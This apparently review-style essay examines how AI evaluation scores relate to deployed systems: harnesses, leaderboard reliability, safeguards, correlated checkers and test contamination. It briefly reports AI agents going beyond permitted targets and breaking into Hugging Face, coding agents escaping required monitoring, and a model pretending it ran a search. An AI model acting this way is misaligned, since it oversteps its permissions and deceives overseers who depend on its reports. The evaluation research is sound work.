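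Gringras used his own simple versions of the harnesses, and he built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. With Opus excluded from the results, the average loss under map-reduce was 5.6 points, and the remaining models still differed significantly in how they responded to the harnesses. He concludes that safety has to be tested in each configuration.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

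A harness that helps some models and hurts others can change which model ranks first. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how seriously this affects agent leaderboards. Their main data were almost 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, with 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

They asked how well a leaderboard's order would hold up with other tasks and harnesses of the same kind. For a ranking of models, the reliability of that order is

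$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ the variance due to some models suiting some tasks, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining noise. The evaluator controls the number of harnesses, $n_a$, and the number of tasks, $n_i$. The formula omits any harness effect that raises every model's score equally, because it leaves their order unchanged. Gringras's small average effect therefore does not show that rankings are stable across harnesses.

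Suppose the lasting differences have a variance of 1, the match between model and harness has a variance of 2, and the evaluator uses two harnesses. With an unlimited number of tasks, the last two terms vanish and the reliability is 1/(1 + 2/2), or 0.5. Using ten harnesses would raise it to 0.83. If the evaluator is instead ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, the match is part of each system's quality, so its variance belongs in the numerator. More tasks can then bring the reliability as close to 1 as the evaluator likes.

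The nine benchmarks showed the same contrast, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed systems but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Some of these estimates rest on little data. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and on USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses. The estimate of how well Online-Mind2Web preserves the ranking of models across harnesses is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The broad pattern is strong enough to be believable, but the figures for individual benchmarks could change considerably with more data.

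Hardy, Azam and colleagues also found that the harness probably has more effect than the model on which tasks an agent solves, even when the overall score stays the same. For the software company, two harnesses that both score 80% may therefore fail on different kinds of bug. The researchers also found that absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

### Can a model test support a claim about deployment?

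Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, draw a more general conclusion. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ everything built around them, such as prompts, memory and tools, and $C$ the context, including the users and the arrangements for oversight. In their example, two clinics use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics' systems behave differently, but every test of $M$ gives the same result for both. Such a test therefore cannot determine $B$ unless $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference.

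Two trained coders scored 16 well-known benchmarks on eight properties that matter in use. None tests whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing sources or stating uncertainties. Only tau-bench earned even partial credit for testing whether users can control how the model works. The coders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Vishwarupe and colleagues then ran three models with four harnesses, which produced 180 transcripts, or 15 for each combination. One harness included an explicit instruction to help the user verify the model's answer. This instruction raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for this behaviour from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with all four harnesses, and Llama 4 Scout responded only weakly.

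The claim in the title is correct if "inferred" means "established" and "alone" is read strictly. The argument from the two clinics is valid, but it would apply to almost any component. Engineers learn a lot from testing brake pads, even though no brake pad test can establish how quickly a car will stop. A model test can likewise be useful without being conclusive, as long as it changes the probabilities enough to affect a decision. The evaluation scores in the six-model comparison at OpenAI, for example, still provided some information about behaviour in production.

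In the researchers' experiment, GPT-4o behaved the same with all four harnesses, so its score with one would have predicted its score with the others. But nobody could have known this without trying several harnesses, and the same prediction for Claude Opus 4.7 would have been badly wrong. These results support a slightly weaker claim than the title's: a model test supports conclusions about deployment only with separate evidence about how much the rest of the system matters.

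The audit is less relevant to the title because it shows what benchmark designers have left out, not what a model test could measure. For example, a benchmark could easily check whether single answers cite their sources. The list of properties also draws partly on earlier work by some of the same researchers, who acknowledge that a list from another research tradition would have revealed other gaps. The researchers want developers to keep using model tests, but to state which configuration they tested and which deployments they think the result applies to.

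### The Llama 4 version on the leaderboard

The tested system can differ from the deployed one even when both have the same model name. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard. The launch text, which the programmer Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", not the version people could download.

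LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, which gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

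Meta replied that it had been experimenting with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry as experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

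This is a separate problem from Meta's private testing of many variants. Even if 1417 had been an accurate score for the experimental version, it would have been little evidence of how well the downloadable one performs. The problem is worse when different versions are used for different benchmarks. If one version scores 90% on chat and 60% on coding, and another scores 60% on chat and 90% on coding, a table with the best score for each shows 90% on both, which neither version achieves.

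Versions can also get mixed up by accident. While checking his data, Gringras found that 2,000 answers recorded for Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he discarded them.

### Changes after release

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them unchanged. In 2025, for instance, Willison noted that GPT-4o had received "another update in ChatGPT". An evaluator's score describes the model as it was on the day of the test, and customers may not find out when the score stops applying.

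The quality of a hosted model can change over time even if its weights do not. In Epoch AI's comparison of hosts, the recently released GLM-4.6 fared noticeably worse than Qwen3, an established model, because hosts had more trouble serving it. According to Epoch AI, new models often come with bugs that hosts fix over time. A score from the first week may therefore be too low for someone who starts using the model a few months later. Epoch AI did not publish repeated measurements of the same hosts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. This problem especially affects independent evaluators, because the public wants their results as soon as a model comes out.

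Changes can also make the deployed system worse. A host that lowers its limit on answer length will cut off answers to the hardest problems first, since these need the most reasoning. An update to the weights may improve the average answer while making the model worse at one customer's task, and the customer could not detect this from their own score from before the update.

### Testing with the safeguards off

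Developers sometimes deliberately remove some of the deployed system's safeguards before a test, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests or monitors that stop a session. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

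The 48% figure measures what Sol tends to do without safeguards. It does not show how often customers' sessions go out of bounds, because the production safeguards would block some attempts. The comparison with Astra is evidence of a change in the model itself only if Astra was also tested without safeguards.

It is useful to test a model with its safeguards off, because users may find a way round a filter, a monitor may fail, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without either. A developer that tests only the protected system may also attribute to the model safety that comes from the filter. Suppose a model could carry out 60% of the attacks in a hacking test, but a filter refuses nine requests in ten. If the refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the protected system will score 6%. That is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user could get from the system, but far too low an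 estimate of what someone who stole the weights could do.

Testing with safeguards on measures how much harm still gets through and how much legitimate work the safeguards obstruct. A hospital choosing an assistant needs to know both, and it cannot work them out from the unprotected model's score. A safeguard also helps less if it misses the same cases in which the model goes wrong.

### When to test the model and when to test the system

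What to test depends on who will control the rest of the configuration. The model is the right thing to test when the conclusion has to hold for systems that do not exist yet or that the evaluator does not control. This is the case for a company choosing a base model for a harness it plans to build, researchers measuring progress in models, and developers who publish their models' weights. They all need to test with more than one harness, because with only one they would credit the model with any advantage that came from a lucky match between the model and that harness.

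A wider range of benchmarks also helps when the conclusion is about models in general. Hardy, Azam and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

When testing for dangerous abilities, an evaluator has to look for the model's highest score across harnesses rather than the average, because someone who wants to misuse the model will choose the harness that works best. In OpenAI's experiment, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games. An evaluator who used only the official, generic harness would have concluded that Sol was much worse at learning new games than it was.

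The whole system is the right thing to test when someone is going to rely on a particular product. A buyer does not need to know whether a good score comes from the model or the harness, and the leaderboard study suggests that fixed systems are much easier to rank. Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard harness to compare models and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess what the best systems can do. However, a whole-system result applies more narrowly. If the vendor replaces the model or rewrites the harness, the old score is only indirect evidence about the new system.

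The software company is buying an agent, so it needs a score for the agent it will run. If the differences Epoch AI found are a guide, a score for the same model in another harness could be 11 or 15 points too high or too low. With twenty unreviewed merges a day, a published score of 80% could then correspond to one or two faulty changes a day, or to six or seven.

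## Why a system's reliability is not its model's reliability

Suppose the software company gets a score of 80% for the exact agent it plans to run. That is still an average over single attempts at separate tasks. Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required every time someone relies on it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites an international standard that adds two conditions, a stated period of time and stated circumstances. A benchmark score for the model alone is even further from this, for the following reason:

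1. A system can fail through any of its parts, through the connections between them, or through a weakness that several parts share.
2. A model benchmark observes one part.
3. The model's score therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the system's reliability.

The conclusion also assumes that the rest of the system can both correct the model's mistakes and add failures of its own. If a harness only passed on the model's answers and never failed, the system would be exactly as reliable as the model.

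### Many steps in a row

To fix a bug, an agent has to find the relevant code, edit it, run the tests and interpret the results, which may take dozens of steps. If every step is necessary and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ succeed is $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
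| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a benchmark of 500 single-step questions, a model with 99% accuracy would get about five wrong, and a model with 99.9% accuracy would get one or none wrong. Over a 100-step task, a system built on the first model would usually fail, while one built on the second would usually succeed.

These figures assume that nothing corrects a failed step, but many harnesses correct some of them. If the harness detects 90% of failed steps and retries each of them once, success per step rises from 99% to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 99.9%. All 100 steps then succeed in about 90% of runs, as they would without retries if the model made a tenth as many errors.

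Steps may also fail together. If the only cause of failure is that the agent sometimes misunderstands the request, either every step is wrong or none is, and 100 steps succeed as often as one does. Without knowing how the failures are related, one can say only that

$$\max(0,\ 1 - n(1-p)) \le P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) \le p.$$

If each step is 99% reliable, this gives a range of 80% to 99% for 20 steps and 0% to 99% for 100. The upper bound is an exception to the argument's conclusion, because a system cannot be more reliable than a necessary step that nothing else in the system can correct.

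Early errors can also make later ones more likely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became argumentative or declared its feelings for users in long conversations until Microsoft limited how long conversations could be. The paper lists how errors build up over long runs as an open question, so the table is a guide to how much small error rates can matter, not a forecast for any real agent.

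### Checkers that miss the same mistakes

Many systems have a second model check the agent's work. If the agent gets 10% of its changes wrong and the checker catches 90% of those, 1% of all changes are wrong and get through. If the checker tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent and catches only half, 5% get through. Testing the checker separately might not reveal this, because it could catch 90% of the mistakes that human programmers make and still miss half of the agent's.

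A second checker, like a second test, adds little if it misses the same mistakes as the first.

There is some evidence from forecasting that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging those of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents built on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A prediction market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. The market's margin of error was 5.2 points, so it may not really have been worse, but it showed no benefit from having ten agents.

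Combining models from different companies may not make a system much more reliable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes.

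An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three perfect forecasters asked about a fair coin would all say 50% and make the same error, so part of the correlation between the models' errors reflects events that nobody could predict. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim that models agree too much depends on a baseline the analyst has to choose.

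The company does not need such a baseline, because a fault that the agent makes and the checker misses reaches the codebase whatever the reason for the miss, whether the two share training data or the bug would have fooled anyone. To estimate how often the checker misses the agent's faults, the company could take 100 of the agent's changes that its engineers found to be faulty and count how many the checker flags. The result will be too favourable if the engineers overlook some of the faults that the checker also misses.

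### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineers traditionally looked for the part that had failed. In *STPA Handbook*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson explains that unsafe interactions between parts can also cause accidents, even when no part has failed. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), maps the controller of each process, the commands the controller can give and the feedback it receives. Analysts then look for circumstances in which giving, omitting or delaying a command would be dangerous. *System safety* (2018), an essay on her work, quotes her warning that improving one part of a system can make the whole perform worse.

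Suppose the company's agent finishes a change every two minutes, a script releases each change that passes the tests, and a monitor reports suspicious changes within 30 minutes. One change loosens a permission that the tests were not meant to cover. Every part works as specified, but by the time the monitor reports the change, the script has released up to 15 more, some of which depend on the loosened permission.

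No test of the monitor alone could establish that 30 minutes was too long, because how fast the monitor needs to be depends on the agent and the release script. This is true even if we count its slowness as a failure.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agents can change its own software. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents. One of their concerns was that a 30-minute monitoring delay is long relative to how fast agents act. The documents named the controls that enforce rules, such as access restrictions and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules. Code review examined one change at a time, so a series of acceptable changes could gradually weaken the protections. The documents also identified who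 had the authority to widen an agent's deployment, but not who could narrow it.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that a gap in public documents does not prove a gap inside any company. Other analysts might also have listed different hazards. Mylius (2025) similarly concluded in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the method can find causes that less structured analysis may miss. Both studies support the claim that a system can fail through its connections, but neither estimates how often such accidents happen or gives a figure that the company could combine with a benchmark score.

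### When the harness does the model's work

A benchmark may report a score under a model's name without observing what that model does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records.

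In the benchmark's standard setup, the harness did all of this itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer also checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report instead of comparing the records with the correct ones, so a set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

The researchers then changed the harness and the scorer separately, using seven models on the task with duplicate records. With the standard harness, all seven models submitted identical records, so they tied at 0.987 with the original scorer and at 1.000 with one that checked the records. When the models had to do the work themselves, they got these average scores over five runs:

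| Model | Original scorer | Scorer that checks the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Both the scorer and the harness had to be changed to show what the models could do. Changing only the scorer left every model tied, and changing only the harness gave Llama half marks for records that were all wrong.

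Llama's results also show that a system can do better than its model. Llama failed every time when it did the work itself, but the system containing it succeeded every time when the harness did the work. That tie between models is a serious fault in a test of models, but it would suit a company that needed the records, because it could use the cheapest model or none. A system can also do worse than its model, since a host that cuts answers short can make a good model fail.

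ComtradeBench is a small, artificial benchmark, and some of the zeros reflect trouble submitting the records more than trouble collecting them. The scoring fault does not affect every benchmark, since Zhang and colleagues found that tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, correctly rejected altered results.

### The same average with different failures

Even a benchmark that measures the right part of the system usually reports only average performance. An agent that solves 80% of tasks might fail at random on any task, or it might always solve the same 80% and never the rest.

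| Chance of success | Random failures | Failures tied to particular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one task | 80% | 80% |
| Eight attempts at the same task, all successful | 17% | 80% |
| Eight attempts at the same task, at least one successful | Almost 100% | 80% |
| One attempt at each of eight different tasks, all successful | 17% | 17% |

The difference matters most to someone who needs the same job done repeatedly, such as an airline that handles the same kind of refund request all day. The software company's bugs are mostly new, so either agent has a 17% chance of making eight good changes in a row. But the company would manage the two agents differently. It could run the erratic agent several times on each bug and keep a successful attempt, if it could recognise one. It could find out which kinds of bug the other agent fails on and give those to its engineers.

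Failures that look random may have a fixable cause. GPT-4o solved the duplicate-records task in some runs and failed completely in others. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the task 30 times, the model succeeded in all 14 runs in which it changed a request that had the wrong page number, and failed in the 16 runs in which it left the request unchanged. A harness that corrected the page number might remove most of this apparent randomness.

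Models with similar averages can also differ in their worst results. Over 50 runs on five ComtradeBench tasks, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924. GPT-5's lowest score was 0, while Haiku's was 0.787. But GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, and Haiku did in 60%. GPT-5 is therefore more reliable for a user who needs nearly complete records, and Haiku is more reliable for one who can tolerate gaps but not a total failure.

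### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tried to measure such differences across many models. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, they divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
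- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 airline tasks left in tau-bench after 24 with errors were removed. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed data formats.

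Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. Newer models had more accurate confidence estimates and broke fewer rules. Outcomes remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The overall score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm. It is not a probability of success, as four agents from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA show:

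| Accuracy | Overall reliability score | Consistency of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The agent with 25.7% accuracy has a higher reliability score than the one with 62.8% because of how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful attempts at task $t$, outcome consistency is the average of $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ across tasks. The squared term is 1 for a task the agent always fails as well as for one it always solves.

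This weakens the main comparison between accuracy and reliability. A model that fails almost every task is highly consistent, and its consistency can fall as it begins to solve some tasks some of the time, even though it has become more useful. The small rise in the overall score is therefore partly due to how it is measured. The finding that agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next does not depend on that comparison, and it matters more to a buyer.

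Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as a working measure, not a new definition of reliability. They used only one harness for each benchmark, so they cannot show how much of the inconsistency came from the models. They also set the randomness of the models' output to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

### Whether better models make the rest matter less

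The harness, checkers and reviewers might matter less as models improve, and the duplicate-records task offers some support for this. The four strongest models got every record right with or without the harness's help, while the weaker ones depended on it. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

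As the model improves, the rest of the system has fewer model errors to correct, but the other parts still fail as often as before. A checker that catches 90% of errors prevents nine failures per 100 tasks if the model errs 10% of the time, but only 0.9 if it errs 1% of the time. If the other parts cause a failure in 2% of tasks, independently of the model, then reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 1% would raise the system's success rate from 88% to 97%. The share of failures due only to the other parts would rise from about 15% to 66%, and further improvements in the model could raise the success rate only to 98%.

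Even a strong model can depend on its harness. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, with a harness based on Claude Code than with the leaderboard's own, although part of the improvement came from corrections to the grading. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a more recent example. These cases do not show whether harnesses matter less on average for strong models than for weak ones. To find out, researchers would have to run models of different strengths in the same set of harnesses and compare how much each model's scores vary.

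People also change the system when they get a better model, usually by giving the model more freedom. Carlucci and colleagues list safeguards that do not match the deployed model's abilities as a hazard, and a company can create that hazard by upgrading the model and changing nothing else. A more capable agent may also start new processes that existing safeguards do not cover. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that its required monitoring had not covered some workloads its agents launched.

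If the software company's agent gets 10% of its changes wrong and engineers catch 90% of the faults, 1% of the agent's changes are merged with faults. If the company switches to an agent that gets 3% wrong and stops reviewing its work, that figure triples. The better agent does justify lighter review, since engineers would need to catch only two thirds of its faults to keep the figure at 1%. But its faults may be harder to spot, so the company would have to measure how many of them engineers catch before reducing the review.

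## Keeping tests separate from training and close to use

The software company can find out for itself how many of the agent's faults its engineers catch, but for much else it depends on tests that other people built and ran. Such a test is most useful if it had no influence on the agent's training or selection, and if its tasks and conditions resemble the company's own. Evaluators have methods for pursuing both aims, but those that keep a test separate often make it less realistic, and the most realistic data usually belong to the developer whose system is being tested.

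### Secret items with a published design

Keeping the items secret prevents developers from training on them, by accident or on purpose. But users of a fully secret benchmark have to take a lot on trust. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hiding only the questions, the answer key and the marking rules. The evaluator would publish the design, which covers the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures it.

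One example they draw on is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes the test specifications, along with studies of how well scores predict university grades. Critics can therefore dispute what the exam measures without seeing next year's questions.

AI tests leak more easily than exams because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives the full text of every question and may keep it, whereas a student forgets most of them. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, which it developed with CAISI, now renamed CAISSI. A Scale executive told reporters that the data were held out and that models had never seen them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But Scale has already tested about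 30 models on the questions. If it did so through the developers' servers, whether the questions stay secret now depends on what those developers do with their logs.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find, because only the owner can check a private benchmark, whereas anyone can open the test files of a public one such as SWE-bench. Truong and colleagues add that the owner may be selling access or advice to the developers it ranks. An independent auditor could restore some trust by confidentially inspecting a random sample of the items. If the auditor checked 50 items from a set of 500 and found no faults, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the whole set was faulty.

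Private items don't prevent training on the test task, and a published design even tells developers what kind of task to buy.

### Tasks newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a task written after its training ended. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that LiveCodeBench and LiveBench keep adding problems for this reason. New tasks don't need to be secret at first, so outsiders can inspect them.

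Truong and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets had been equally hard for GPT-4, all ten successes would have fallen among the older problems by chance only about once in 185,000 times. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the recent problems may also have been harder.

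A task stops being new once a later model trains on it. Whether a task is new therefore depends on the date of the model's last update, which customers may not know. An agent with internet access can also find fixes published after that date. New tasks also accumulate slowly. If the company gets 25 usable bug reports a month, it needs four months to collect 100, and a score of 80% on those has a standard error of 4 points. Collecting 500 would take 20 months, and by then the company would probably be considering a different agent.

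### Limits on attempts

Even when test items are secret and new, a developer can submit 20 versions and publish the best score. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, addresses this by splitting the test data, so that competitors see their scores on one part while they work and the final ranking is based on a hidden part. The reusable holdout goes further by limiting what each score reveals.

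A cap on submissions is cruder. In the earlier example of 20 equally good agents, a cap of two would reduce the average excess in the best score from 3.8 points to 1.2.

A cap on attempts works only if the organiser runs every test, and a developer may get round it by entering under several names. Developers can also lose attempts through bad luck, such as when a lost connection makes a run fail.

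### Sending the model to the data

In sequestered testing, the evaluator keeps the data on its own machines and the developer submits the software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one such test. NIST copies each submission to a machine with no network connection, runs it on every hidden item and publishes only the score. The items cannot leak through the developer's logs because the developer never receives them.

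In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a broader programme called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations with unpublished data can propose a task, and developers can volunteer models to attempt it. NIST then publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The *AITE Overview* states that results for all submitted systems will appear under the submitting organisation's name. This would reveal repeated attempts, which a developer can hide when it tests its own model.

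AITE began with three tests and results from one example model:

| Subject of the test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

All three depend on interpreting images, so the software company would learn almost nothing about its agent from them. According to NIST's *FAQs*, users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once AITE has many tests (NIST eventually wants hundreds).

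Developers must also be willing to hand over their models. NIST promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government material. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

### Does hiding test data delay saturation?

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. If developers reach that point by training on the test items, private benchmarks should last longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this difference in 60 text benchmarks. They measured saturation with an index,

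$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error.

Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning they had an index of at least 0.7. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, so the researchers advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone.

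The advice is sensible, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If keeping a benchmark private halved its risk of saturation, from 48% to 24%, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among the four would fall from about two to about one, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

Even a firm result would not show that keeping a test private fails to protect its validity. A private test can saturate because models have become good at the task, and its high scores are then accurate. A contaminated public test can keep separating models for years if some developers trained on it more than others.

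Benchmark age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for item count partly reflects how the saturation index is calculated, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even when the gap between models stays the same.

The figure of 29 also depends on how the researchers calculated that error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with $n$ items as if it had only √n. For a benchmark of 500 tasks where the best model scores 90% and the fifth 85%, this gives an index of about 0.77, which they would class as high saturation. Counting all 500 tasks gives about 0.003, which they would class as very low. When they reran the analysis with the full number of items, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

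### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The remedies so far keep a test away from training but do nothing to make it resemble ordinary use. OpenAI tried to fix this by building tests from its users' conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
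2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for the model that grades them, then count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

Ordinary safety tests use unusually difficult cases, which models easily recognise as tests. Replaying past conversations makes the cases more typical and harder to recognise. When another model classified conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

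OpenAI applied the method to four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The researchers finalised the forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had changed the procedure after the model's release.

When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where OpenAI also had results from its usual test of difficult prompts. That test was right in 7 of them. But a developer does not know before release which categories will change that much.

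The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average accuracy was no better by their chosen measure. Many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. Among the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11.

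The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. These conversations matched real use, so any large remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspect a difference between their software for generating replies and the software used in production, which they say they have since corrected.

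Rare disasters are harder to detect, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method also replaces only one reply, so it may miss failures that develop as users adapt to the new model.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a session with a coding agent is harder because each step depends on files, programs and online services that may have changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead used a second model to simulate the responses of these tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees.

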